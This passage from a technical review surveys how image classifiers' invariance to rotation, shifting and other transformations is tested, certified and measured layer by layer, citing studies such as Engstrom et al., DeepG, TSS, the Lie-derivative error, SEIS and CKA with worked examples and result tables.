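Results also vary by class, which a single average over all classes would hide. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf, 2018) tested AlexNet and a ResNet on images from one ImageNet class at a time, applying transformations of increasing strength. Both networks kept their predictions up to a threshold that differed between classes. The average probability of "orange" was the same at every rotation angle, presumably because a rotated orange looks much like the original. For objects with an axis of symmetry, the probability fell and then recovered at 180 degrees.

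### What a sample can show

Suppose a classifier keeps its label in all of 1,000 tests. If the true rate of label changes is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.003, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Showing that fewer than one label in 10,000 changes therefore takes about 30,000 tests with no changes.

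Rotating ten photographs to 100 angles each also gives 1,000 tests, but they aren't independent, because a photograph that passes at 20 degrees will probably pass at 21. In effect the tester has only ten independent observations. If all ten photographs pass at every angle tried, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of photographs that fail at one or more of those angles is 26 percent.

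The average over angles and images also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few images or spread across all of them. Suppose two classifiers both have a label agreement of 97 percent over 100 angles. With the first, 3 percent of images fail at every angle and the rest never fail, while with the second, every image fails at three angles. Taking a majority vote over several slightly rotated copies of an image would remove most of the second classifier's failures, but it would not help the first. The share of images that pass at every angle is 97 percent for the first classifier and zero for the second.

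To tell these cases apart, the tester has to record results for each image and test enough angles. If the tester picks ten of the 100 angles at random for each image, 3 percent of images would fail at least once with the first classifier and 27 percent with the second. Ten angles are therefore enough to distinguish the classifiers, but they miss most of the second classifier's failures, since every image fails at one or more of the 100 angles.

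Spacing the angles evenly can reduce the number needed. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far JPEG compression of varying strength spread out the outputs of CLIP, an image encoder trained with captions. Their estimate levelled off with five evenly spaced strengths, compared with 20 randomly chosen ones. Rotation is probably harder to cover than compression, because Engstrom and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers failed at angles scattered across the range with gaps between them. An image could therefore pass at two angles and fail somewhere in between.

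### Searching for the worst case

Engstrom and colleagues measured how much the worst case differs from the average. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees, shifted them by up to about 10 percent of their width and height, and filled the gaps with black. Their most thorough test combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, a grid of 775 transformations. An image counted as correctly classified only if the classifier got all 775 versions right.

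Three other tests in the paper need less computation: a single random transformation, the worst of ten random ones, and a gradient search. The search starts from a random transformation and takes 200 small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on each test.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
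| Unchanged images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 on the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

A CIFAR-10 classifier can be 60.9 percent accurate under random transformations and still misclassify nearly every image under at least one transformation in the range. The ImageNet network's accuracy drops by 13 percentage points on average and by 45 in the worst case.

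The gradient search did badly, although similar searches are the standard way to find tiny pixel changes that fool a network. On CIFAR-10 it found no more errors than a single random transformation did. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with plots of the error against angle and shift, which have many low peaks where a search that only climbs gets stuck. Only three numbers (an angle and two shifts) describe each transformation, so trying hundreds of combinations is practical.

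A grid could miss failures between its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly compared with a coarser one. This suggests that a moderately sized grid finds most of the failures, at least for the networks in that study.

Classifiers fail on rotated and shifted images even when no part of the image leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with each picture on a larger black canvas, which kept the whole picture visible, and trained new networks on such pictures. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was even lower, at 15.4 percent, so lost content can't be the main cause. Accuracy also depended on what filled the gaps left by rotating and shifting. Networks trained with black gaps did much worse when reflected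 pixels filled the gaps in the test, and vice versa.

A remedy that improves accuracy in a random test can also do little in a worst-case test. Training the ImageNet network on random rotations and shifts raised its accuracy under one random transformation from 63.4 to 68.6 percent, but its worst-case accuracy on the grid rose only from 31.4 to 32.9 percent. Engstrom and colleagues raised grid accuracy to 52.8 percent by trying ten random transformations of each training image and training on the one with the largest error. Adding a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies at test time raised it to 56 percent.

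An MNIST network trained to resist small pixel changes was less robust to rotations and shifts than the ordinary network, with a grid accuracy of 1.2 percent compared with 26.0 percent.

### Proving invariance over a whole range

Testing individual angles cannot prove that a classifier keeps its label over a whole range, because infinitely many angles lie between any two grid points. Certification methods instead calculate limits on the outputs that hold for every angle in the range. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents a system called DeepG that finds limits on each pixel's value in the rotated image, then passes them through the network.

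They illustrate the first stage with one pixel of an MNIST digit as the digit rotates by an angle φ between 0 and 45 degrees (0.785 radians). Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

1. DeepG computes the pixel's value at a few random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. It fits the closest straight line that lies on or below all five points, which is 1.07 − 0.9φ. This line isn't yet a valid lower limit between the samples. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, and no pixel can be brighter than 1.
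3. It calculates how far the line can rise above the true value anywhere in the range, using a limit on how fast the pixel can change with the angle. Here the answer is at most 0.10.
4. It lowers the line by that amount, to 0.97 − 0.9φ, which lies below the true value at every angle.

The same steps in reverse give an upper line. Once every pixel has both lines, a separate program carries these limits through the network layer by layer to compute the lowest and highest possible score for each class. If the lowest score for the correct class exceeds the highest score for every other class, no rotation in the range can change the label.

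The lines also enclose many images that are not rotations of the original. The network might misclassify one of those, and then the proof fails even if the network classifies every real rotation correctly. Without a certificate, the invariance is therefore undecided for that image, and only a misclassified rotation shows that it fails.

Balunović and colleagues used both certification and random rotations to test images that the network classified correctly before rotation. On MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees, they certified 87.8 percent of the images. Trying 100 random rotations per image caused no misclassifications, so the remaining 12.2 percent were undecided. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, they also certified 87.8 percent, and random rotations caused misclassifications for 10.8 percent, which left 1.4 percent undecided. An older method that bounds each pixel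 with a fixed lowest and highest value, instead of sloping lines, certified 7.1 percent on MNIST and 28.4 percent on CIFAR-10.

These networks had special training to make proofs easier. For shifts of up to two pixels on MNIST, DeepG certified 12 percent of images for an ordinarily trained network and 77 percent for a network trained on shifted images and on images with adversarial pixel noise.

The main obstacle for DeepG has been computing time. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced its step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. This cut the time for an MNIST image from 211 seconds to 0.4. They used the extra speed to split the range of angles into smaller intervals, each with tighter lines, and prove each interval separately. They certified 86 of the 98 correctly classified MNIST test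 images with 6-degree intervals and all 98 with 1-degree intervals, so the 12 images that the wider intervals left undecided were also safe.

For CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 10 degrees, Cohen and colleagues certified 65 of 100 test images. The network misclassifies 26 of the 100 without any rotation, so they certified 87.8 percent of the 74 it classifies correctly, which matches the earlier figure. They also certified 18 percent of images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network with no special training for rotation.

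A certified rate depends on the method of proof as well as on the network. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a verifier fast enough to use during training, so they could train the network to be easy to certify. Cohen and colleagues compared this verifier with their own. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, both certified about 63 percent of images. On the network from Balunović and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues' verifier certified 65 percent, while the verifier of Yang and colleagues never certified more than 23 percent, however finely the range was divided.

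Each certificate proves that the label stays the same for one image, over one range of angles and with one method of interpolation. The probabilities may still change. The share of certified images is an estimate from a sample, and 65 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 55 to 74 percent.

The networks in these experiments are also far smaller than current vision encoders. Balunović and colleagues certified rotations of only up to 2 degrees for their two largest, both residual networks. The slower one took about 28 minutes per image. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) presents a method for widely used ImageNet networks and tests them against combined rotation, shifting and scaling.

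### Guarantees for a smoothed classifier

Another way to get a guarantee is to change the classifier. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) builds a smoothed classifier around any network. The smoothed classifier applies many random transformations to the input, runs the network on each result, and returns the class with the highest average probability.

Suppose the smoothed classifier adds a random amount of brightness to an image before each run. If someone has already brightened the image by 0.1, the total change is the random amount plus 0.1. The network still receives nearly the same mixture of brightness levels, so the average probabilities can't change much. If the leading class is well ahead of the second, it is guaranteed to stay ahead for every change of brightness up to some limit, which one can calculate from the size of the lead and the spread of the random changes.

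Rotation is harder because each turn adds interpolation error, so rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 doesn't give quite the same result as rotating it once by 30. Li and colleagues compute the rotated image at many sampled angles, calculate how much the image at any other angle can differ from the nearest sample, and account for that difference in the guarantee.

This method works on full-size photographs. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified correct labels for 30.4 percent of images under rotations of up to 30 degrees. The ordinary ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues labeled 45.0 percent of images correctly at all 31 angles tested, but with no guarantee for the angles in between. The two figures come from different networks, so the difference between them does not measure how much requiring a guarantee lowers the percentage.

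The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and does not cover the original network running without the random transformations. It is also weaker than a proof from DeepG, because the average probabilities are estimated from a finite number of random runs, and there is a small chance that the estimate is wrong. Cohen and colleagues, who want to verify systems that detect runways for landing aircraft, rule out smoothing for this reason.

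### Current encoders under blur, compression and weather

Liu and colleagues ran output tests on classifiers built from two widely used encoders. They paired CLIP with a zero-shot classifier, which compares the image with each class name and picks the closest match, and DINOv2 with a final layer trained on labelled images. They applied nine kinds of change that photographs commonly undergo, each at several strengths. The table gives the average accuracy for five of these changes on ImageNet and on Food101, a set of food photographs.

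| Images | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.2% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

Most of the drops are modest, but they are averages over strengths, and Engstrom and colleagues' results give reason to expect larger drops in the worst case. The drops also don't show that DINOv2 is the more stable encoder, because the DINOv2 model was larger and its classifier was trained on labelled images.

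For a fairer comparison, Liu and colleagues used CLIP and DINOv2 encoders of the same architecture and size and compared their embeddings, the lists of numbers they output for each image. They measured the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the altered versions of one image. The radius is 0 if the embedding never changes and at most 1. Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP. Under defocus blur, it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP, so neither encoder is more stable in general. Transformer-based CLIP models, however, were more stable than convolutional ones of similar size under all nine changes.

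Classification accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. The test did not include rotation, shifting or rescaling, so it does not show how these encoders respond to these changes.

### Recognising a rotation is a different task

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can also act as classifiers. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested six of them with the SERGE benchmark. They showed each model two images and asked whether rotating the first would give the second. It would in half of the pairs, while in the rest the second image was a rotated copy of a different picture. The next table gives the share of correct answers for each kind of pair. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare.

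| Images | Angles | GPT-5.2, rotated copies | GPT-5.2, different pictures | Gemini 2.5 Pro, rotated copies | Gemini 2.5 Pro, different pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90°, 180°, 270° | 99% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Sketches of objects | 90°, 180°, 270° | 85% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Omniglot characters | 10° to 90° | 70% | 81% | 55% | 99% |
| Printed English letters | 10° to 90° | 53% | 95% | 79% | 100% |
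| Handwritten English letters | 10° to 90° | 39% | 97% | 37% | 100% |

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these figures may not describe what is now available.

GPT-5.2 recognised 99 percent of rotated photographs but only 70 percent of rotated Omniglot characters. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising familiar content and can't compare shapes reliably without it. However, the photographs and characters were rotated by different angles, which could explain some of the gap. Sketches were rotated by the same angles as photographs, so the model's lower score of 85 percent on sketches is better evidence for this conclusion.

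The results for English letters fit it less well. The English alphabet is far more familiar to GPT-5.2 than most Omniglot scripts, yet the model recognised fewer rotated English letters. This may be partly because it answered "yes" more readily on Omniglot, where it also accepted 19 percent of the wrong pairs. Counting both kinds of pair, it was right 76 percent of the time on Omniglot, 74 percent on printed English letters and 68 percent on handwritten ones, so the familiar script still had no advantage.

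The prompt also affected the scores. When Qiu and colleagues put two worked examples before the question, GPT-5.2 recognised 85 percent of the rotated Malayalam characters, up from 34 percent, and its wrong "yes" answers increased only slightly.

None of these figures measures whether a class label stays the same when an image is rotated. A model can recognise that an image is an upside-down copy of a 6 and still be right to label it a 9. Conversely, a classifier that outputs "dog" for every photograph of a dog, at any angle, is invariant to rotation on those photographs, but we can't tell from its labels whether two of them show the same dog.

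Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to name the object in each pair. One small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, named the object in every pair of photographs but did no better than guessing on the rotation question. The upright photograph was always in view, so the model could have named the object from that image alone, and its correct answers do not show that its labels are invariant to rotation. An output test would have to show the rotated photograph by itself and compare the answer with the one for the upright photograph. As *SEIS* points out, even matching answers would not reveal whether the network had discarded the orientation or still stored it in another form.

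## Measuring invariance layer by layer

If a classifier gives an upright photograph and its rotated copy the same label, it may have discarded the orientation in its first layers or only in its last one. The difference is visible only in the network's internal activations.

Exact invariance in an early layer carries through to every later layer, but a whole network can be invariant even when none of its layers is, as Kvinge and colleagues proved. For example, a network might take a point (x, y) in the plane as input. The first layer doubles the second coordinate, giving u = x and v = 2y, and the second layer computes u² + v²/4. The output is x² + y², the squared distance from the origin, which does not change when the input is rotated about the origin. But neither layer is invariant on its own. Rotating the input changes the first layer's output, and the second layer gives 1 at (1, 0) but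 0.25 at (0, 1), a quarter turn away.

Whether the first layer is equivariant depends on how we expect the hidden values to change when the input rotates. When the input moves around a circle, the hidden point moves around an ellipse twice as tall as it is wide. The first layer is not equivariant if we expect the hidden point to rotate in a circle. But if we accept movement around the ellipse as the hidden version of a rotation, the first layer is exactly equivariant and the second exactly invariant.

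In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove for a large class of networks that if the whole network is exactly equivariant, the group can act on the hidden layers in a way that makes each layer equivariant, leaving aside neurons that contribute nothing. The proof assumes that any two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only by symmetries of the hidden layers, such as a reordering of the neurons. Mathematicians have proved this assumption for several kinds of network, but it remains unproven for networks that use ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative values with zero.

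A measure of equivariance inside a network therefore has to assume how the activations should change, learn it from data, or avoid the question.

### Distance from the value that equivariance requires

Kvinge and colleagues take the first route with a measure called G-EED (empirical equivariance deviation for a group G). It has four steps.

1. Choose a finite group, such as the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, and a sample of images.
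2. For every image x and every rotation g, compute f(gx), where f is the network up to the layer of interest.
3. Work out the value that f(gx) should have. If the activations should rotate with the image, this is the rotated f(x). If they should stay the same, it is the average of f over the whole orbit.
4. Measure the distance between the actual and the required value, and average it over all images and rotations.

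As a formula,

E = (1 / |D||G|) Σ m(f(gx), g f̂(x)),

where the sum runs over the |D| images and |G| group elements, m is the chosen distance, and f̂(x) is the average of f over those group elements that should leave the output unchanged.

In the example, the point (1, 1) has hidden values (1, 2). A quarter turn moves the point to (−1, 1), which has hidden values (−1, 2). Rotating (1, 2) by a quarter turn gives (−2, 1), so the hidden layer's deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The final output is 2 in both cases, so its deviation is zero.

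The measure has three versions for image classifiers.

| Version | What it compares | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | each feature map with the rotated map for the original image | negative cosine similarity |
| Latent | the features just before the final classifier with their orbit average | Euclidean distance or negative cosine similarity, divided by its average for different images |
| Softmax | the class probabilities with their orbit average | Kullback–Leibler divergence |

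Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so it ignores their overall size.

Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten with built-in equivariance to 45-degree rotations, all on randomly rotated MNIST digits. Every network was more than 98 percent accurate. In the ordinary networks, the latent and softmax deviations fell during training, so augmentation had made the last layers more invariant. But the channel deviation hardly changed in any layer after a small jump at the start, so augmentation had not made the earlier feature maps rotate with the image.

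This result assumes that a rotation turns each feature map without moving its content to another channel. An ordinary network might detect vertical edges in one channel and horizontal edges in another, so a quarter turn would swap them. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, allow for this by comparing each channel with the rotated channel that matches it best. They trained a seven-layer network on upright digits, on digits turned by multiples of 90 degrees, and on turned digits whose labels also included the angle. The early and middle layers had about the same rotation equivariance in all three cases, and differences appeared only near the end. This supports the conclusion that rotated training data mainly affect the last layers, at least in small digit classifiers.

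The latent and softmax versions can give opposite results for the same network. The untrained networks of Kvinge and colleagues had very stable probabilities under rotation but the least invariant latent features. The latent version divides by the typical distance between different images, so a network doesn't score as more invariant just because it gives all images similar features. The softmax version has no such correction.

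Pretraining had a similarly mixed effect. In four architectures trained to classify ships in overhead photographs, latent features were more invariant to rotation when training started from random weights than when it started from ImageNet weights. Neither starting point gave clearly more invariant softmax outputs.

### Rates of change under very small transformations

G-EED compares an image with a limited number of transformed copies. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, instead calculate how fast the output starts to change when the transformation begins. For a transformation g that grows with a number t, starting from no change at t = 0, the Lie derivative of f at x is

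Lf(x) = d/dt [gₜ⁻¹ f(gₜx)] at t = 0.

The method transforms the input slightly, runs the network, undoes the transformation on the output, and measures how quickly the result departs from the original output f(x) as the transformation grows. If the output should be invariant, the method skips the undoing step.

Rotating a point (x, y) by a tiny angle t, in radians, moves it by t(−y, x). The function x² + y² therefore changes at the rate

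2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0,

so it is invariant. The function f = x changes at the rate −y. At the point (3, 4), its output falls by 4 per radian. At (3, 0) the rate is zero even though the function is not invariant, so a zero at one point proves nothing about the others.

The local equivariance error (LEE) is the squared size of the derivative, averaged over a data set and divided by the number of outputs. For f = x and points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the LEE is the average of y², which is one half.

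A derivative that is zero everywhere does imply invariance to every rotation. A turn of 40 degrees is a succession of tiny turns, and if none of them changes the output, the whole turn does not either. The argument has three conditions:

- The derivative must be zero at every image along the way, including the rotated ones.
- If the group has several independent directions, such as horizontal and vertical shifts, it must be zero for each of them.
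- A continuous path must lead from the unchanged image to every transformation in the group.

Reflections violate the third condition, because no sequence of small rotations turns an image into its mirror image. Suppose a classifier distinguishes the letter b from the letter d at every angle. Its Lie derivative for rotation is zero everywhere, but reflecting a b changes the classifier's output.

Researchers can calculate the derivative for a real network only on a sample of images, so a low LEE is evidence that the network is stable under small transformations of images like those in the sample. Gruver and colleagues also tested shifts of up to ten pixels and found similar trends across models.

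#### Assigning the error to layers

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule. If h is the first part of a network and f the second, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x),

where df describes how strongly the output of f responds to each hidden value. The total error is thus the sum of each part's own error, after the later layers have amplified or weakened it.

The two-layer example shows how this works and how it can mislead. Suppose the hidden point (x, 2y) should rotate in a circle.

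1. The first layer's own Lie derivative is (y, x).
2. The second layer responds to its two inputs at the rates 2x and y, so the first layer contributes 2xy + xy = 3xy to the output.
3. The second layer's own Lie derivative is −3xy.
4. The two contributions add up to zero, as they must for an invariant network.

At the point (1, 1), the contributions are 3 and −3. Gruver and colleagues report the size of each layer's contribution without its sign, and they warn that these sizes need not add up to the total error. Here they would add up to 6 for a network with no error. The contributions also depend on how we assume the hidden layer behaves. If we expect the hidden point to follow the ellipse, both contributions are zero.

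#### Results for 410 classifiers

Gruver and colleagues measured 410 pretrained image classifiers, all from 2022 or earlier. More accurate models tended to have smaller errors for shifts, rotation and shear. Among models of equal accuracy, convolutional networks did not differ significantly from the rest, which included vision transformers. Many trained transformers were more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks. Bouchacourt and colleagues, who studied only one network of each kind, had also concluded that training data matter more than architecture.

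Larger models, more training data and better training recipes all reduced the equivariance error, often by more than Zhang's blurred downsampling did. One of the improved recipes relied heavily on blending or combining training images, which has no obvious connection to shifts. It is therefore hard to tell whether equivariance improves accuracy or good training improves both.

The error was larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images, which are unlike ImageNet photographs. Convolutional networks had no advantage here either.

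The layer-by-layer analysis suggested that aliasing was the main source of error. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and from nonlinear operations such as ReLU. In transformers, the largest contribution came from cutting the image into patches, and the other nonlinear layers shared the rest about equally. In a ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Aliasing affects all three transformations, whereas a cause specific to shifts would probably produce different shares. Gruver and colleagues also prove that aliasing alone produces a shift error.

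Tests with whole-pixel shifts miss part of this error. ReLU acts on each pixel separately, so it commutes exactly with a one-pixel shift but not with a half-pixel shift, which requires interpolation.

### Learning how the activations change

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, used data to estimate how hidden layers in AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, respond to transformations such as rotation, rather than assuming a rule. For a transformation g, they looked for a linear map M that predicts the activations f(gx) for the transformed image from the activations f(x) for the original, so that f(gx) ≈ M f(x) for every image x.

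Lenc and Vedaldi's best method for the deeper layers was to insert M into AlexNet. The first layers processed a transformed image, M moved the activations to their corrected positions and mixed the channels, and the remaining layers classified the result. Lenc and Vedaldi trained only M, using the classification error, to compensate for the transformation.

They also used M to look for invariant channels. They counted a channel as approximately invariant if its original value could replace M's prediction for it, and they replaced as many predictions as they could without making classification more than 5 percent worse. The table gives the results for mirror images and quarter turns. AlexNet's error rate on unchanged images was 43 percent.

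| M inserted after | Error, mirror image | Error, quarter turn | Invariant channels, mirror image | Invariant channels, quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 44% | 75% | – | – |
| Layer 1 | 43% | 44% | 54% | 44% |
| Layer 2 | 45% | 46% | 51% | 11% |
| Layer 3 | 45% | 47% | 62% | 31% |
| Layer 4 | 44% | 49% | 89% | 26% |
| Layer 5 | 44% | 53% | 99.6% | 22% |

Rotating images by 90 degrees raised AlexNet's error rate to 75 percent, but a linear correction after the first layer removed nearly all of the increase. Even after the fifth layer, it removed more than half. So the deeper layers retained most of the information needed to recognise a rotated object, although the rest of the network could not use it without the correction.

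By contrast, AlexNet already classified mirror images almost as well as the originals, and the share of invariant channels rose to nearly 100 percent by the fifth layer. The share fell slightly from layer 1 to layer 2. This does not contradict the rule that invariance carries through to later layers, because the rule applies only to exact invariance, and later layers can amplify a small difference.

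*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) criticises this approach because it handles only affine transformations (which keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel), needs a separate optimisation, and gives results that are hard to interpret.

### Separating lost information from rearranged information

*SEIS* (subspace-based equivariance and invariance scores) compares a layer's activations for a batch of images with those for transformed copies. It does this without training a map, using canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly.

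1. Treat each location in the feature maps as a variable, and each channel of each image as one observation of all the locations.
2. Keep only the main patterns of variation, enough to account for 99 percent of the variance.
3. Find pairs of weighted combinations, one of the original variables and one of the transformed variables, that correlate as strongly as possible.
4. Average these correlations to get the equivariance score.
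5. Multiply each correlation by the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, and average the products to get the invariance score.

Suppose a shift moves all activity from location 1 to location 2. The value at location 1 before the shift then correlates perfectly with the value at location 2 after it. This pair adds 1 to the equivariance average but nothing to the invariance average, because its two values come from different locations. If the layer had lost the information, no pair would correlate strongly, and both scores would be low.

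The invariance and equivariance scores behaved as expected in a test with known answers. Unchanged MNIST activations scored close to 1 on both. Shifting, scaling or rotating the activations kept the equivariance score above 0.85 but sharply lowered the invariance score. Random activations scored near zero on both.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with depth equivariance fell from about 0.95 and invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. The transformations were mild, with rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5 percent and scaling by up to 10 percent. Both scores settled within the first ten of 200 passes through the training data.

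Training with the same transformations raised invariance as well as equivariance. In the deepest layer, invariance was about 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without. A layer can therefore become more stable while position also becomes easier to recover from it. Even 0.41 is far from full invariance, so much of the response to a transformation remains in the layer's spatial pattern.

The training task also affected both measures. A ResNet-50 trained both to classify images and to label their individual pixels scored higher on both than networks trained on either task alone, and the network trained only to classify scored lowest. *SEIS* attributes this to global average pooling, which discards positions, so training for classification doesn't require the network to keep its feature maps aligned.

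### Conflicting results for transformers

*SEIS* also compared networks pretrained on ImageNet, and its results appear to contradict those of Gruver and colleagues.

| Network | Equivariance, from first to last layer | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.94 → 0.51 | 0.14 at the end |
| Vision transformer | 0.44 → 0.59 → 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |

The transformer had much lower equivariance in the early layers and hardly any invariance. Bruintjes and colleagues found a similar result with a different measure. They compared four convolutional networks with a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches. The convolutional networks were more equivariant to shifts and quarter turns in their early and middle layers.

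These findings are compatible with a stable transformer output. After the final pooling step, the transformer's features were more stable under rotation than those of the other five networks. Networks with the least rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers tended to have the most at the end. Gruver and colleagues ranked whole models by their output, while the other two studies examined the intermediate layers.

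*SEIS* leaves out the class token in transformers because this extra token does not belong to any patch and so has no position in the image. This probably widens the gap. Many vision transformers predict from the class token, so the patch tokens can change a great deal while the prediction stays the same.

The findings on model size also appear to conflict because they concern different parts of the network. Bruintjes and colleagues found that widening a network by up to eight times reduced the shift equivariance of its intermediate layers but left invariance at the end of the network about the same. Gruver and colleagues found that larger models had more stable outputs. The loss of equivariance in the intermediate layers is unlikely to result from picking the best-matching channel, since a wider layer has more channels and so more chances of a good match.

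### Why two measures can rank the same networks differently

Measured invariance depends on the choice of distance. Cosine similarity is affected by the average level of the activations. The feature maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding 10 to every value gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose similarity is 0.995. Correlation subtracts each map's average first, so it is −1 in both cases. Because average activation varies from layer to layer, cosine similarity can show false trends with depth. In a ResNet-44, Bruintjes and colleagues found that activation size had a correlation of 0.63 with invariance scores based on cosine similarity, but only 0.11 with scores based on correlation.

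Normalisation can also reverse a ranking. Networks with built-in rotation equivariance were more invariant than ordinary ones by the Euclidean version of latent G-EED, as one would expect, but less invariant by the cosine version. When the cosine version was calculated without dividing by the typical similarity of different images, the equivariant networks came first again. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the equivariant networks kept rotated copies closer together, but that the ordinary networks spread different images further apart.

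The largest errors come from a wrong assumption about how the features should change. Schlesinger and colleagues compared four networks that process sets of points in the plane, including one designed to be exactly equivariant to rotation. They used a version of LEE that divides the size of the derivative by the size of the output, and their own measure, which is based on centred kernel alignment (CKA). For both measures, lower values mean more equivariance.

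| Network | LEE | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Trained with rotated copies | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Trained without rotated copies | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The exactly equivariant network ranked last on LEE, and the untrained one ranked first. The equivariant network's features turned with the input, but LEE counts any change in them as error. A vector (x, y) that turns with the input has the derivative (−y, x), which has the same length, so the ratio of the two lengths is exactly 1. The untrained network scored well because its features were nearly constant.

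*SEIS* has a related weakness. It accounts for movement between locations but not between channels. When Schlesinger and colleagues applied the exact channel changes that a rotation causes in an equivariant network, the scores wrongly indicated that the information had been lost.

### Measures that assume less

CKA compares a layer's activations for the original and transformed images without specifying how the features should change. It computes the similarity between every pair of images in a batch, does the same for their transformed copies, and compares the two tables of similarities. The result is 1 if the tables are the same up to a scale factor. Rotating, reflecting or reordering the features leaves these similarities unchanged, so an equivariant layer scores 1 if its features change in one of these ways.

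Schlesinger and colleagues used CKA to compare networks trained on six tasks with and without rotated copies of the images. Augmentation increased the equivariance of the last layer on most of them, including image classification. The main exception was adding colour to grey images, possibly because that task depends more on texture than on position.

The score can fall below 1 even when equivariance holds. In the two-layer example, the hidden point moves around an ellipse, which stretches some distances and shrinks others. For input points spread evenly around a circle, a quarter turn gives a CKA of 8/17, or about 0.47, although no information is lost and a linear map describes the change exactly.

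CKA can also be too high. When Schlesinger and colleagues discarded values from a feature map without blurring it first, the true equivariance error rose by 62 percent, from 0.134 to 0.217. CKA stayed at about 0.999, because discarding the values changed every image's features slightly but barely affected the similarities between images.

Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, requires even fewer assumptions. Schlesinger and colleagues applied a simple edge filter to all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of four by four pixels. Rotating an image by 180 degrees reverses the sign of this filter's output. A measure that allows only for rotation of the output would give a large error, but the normalised mutual information was 1, its highest value, because each output determines the other. For quarter turns it was 0.20, which correctly ruled out equivariance.

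This approach fails for real layers because their activations are so finely graded that almost every image has a unique output. Any pairing of outputs, even a random one, then looks perfectly predictable.

#### How symmetries in the images affect comparisons

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that CKA can differ between representations that are equally useful. In the paper's simplest case, four ReLU neurons each respond most strongly to a different direction in the plane, and these directions are 90 degrees apart. The inputs are four arrows, also 90 degrees apart.

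If the arrows line up with the neurons' preferred directions, each arrow activates only one neuron, and the similarity between any two arrows is zero. Rotating all the arrows by 45 degrees makes each one activate two neurons and gives neighbouring arrows a similarity of 0.5. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases, but the CKA between the two sets of activations is only 0.82.

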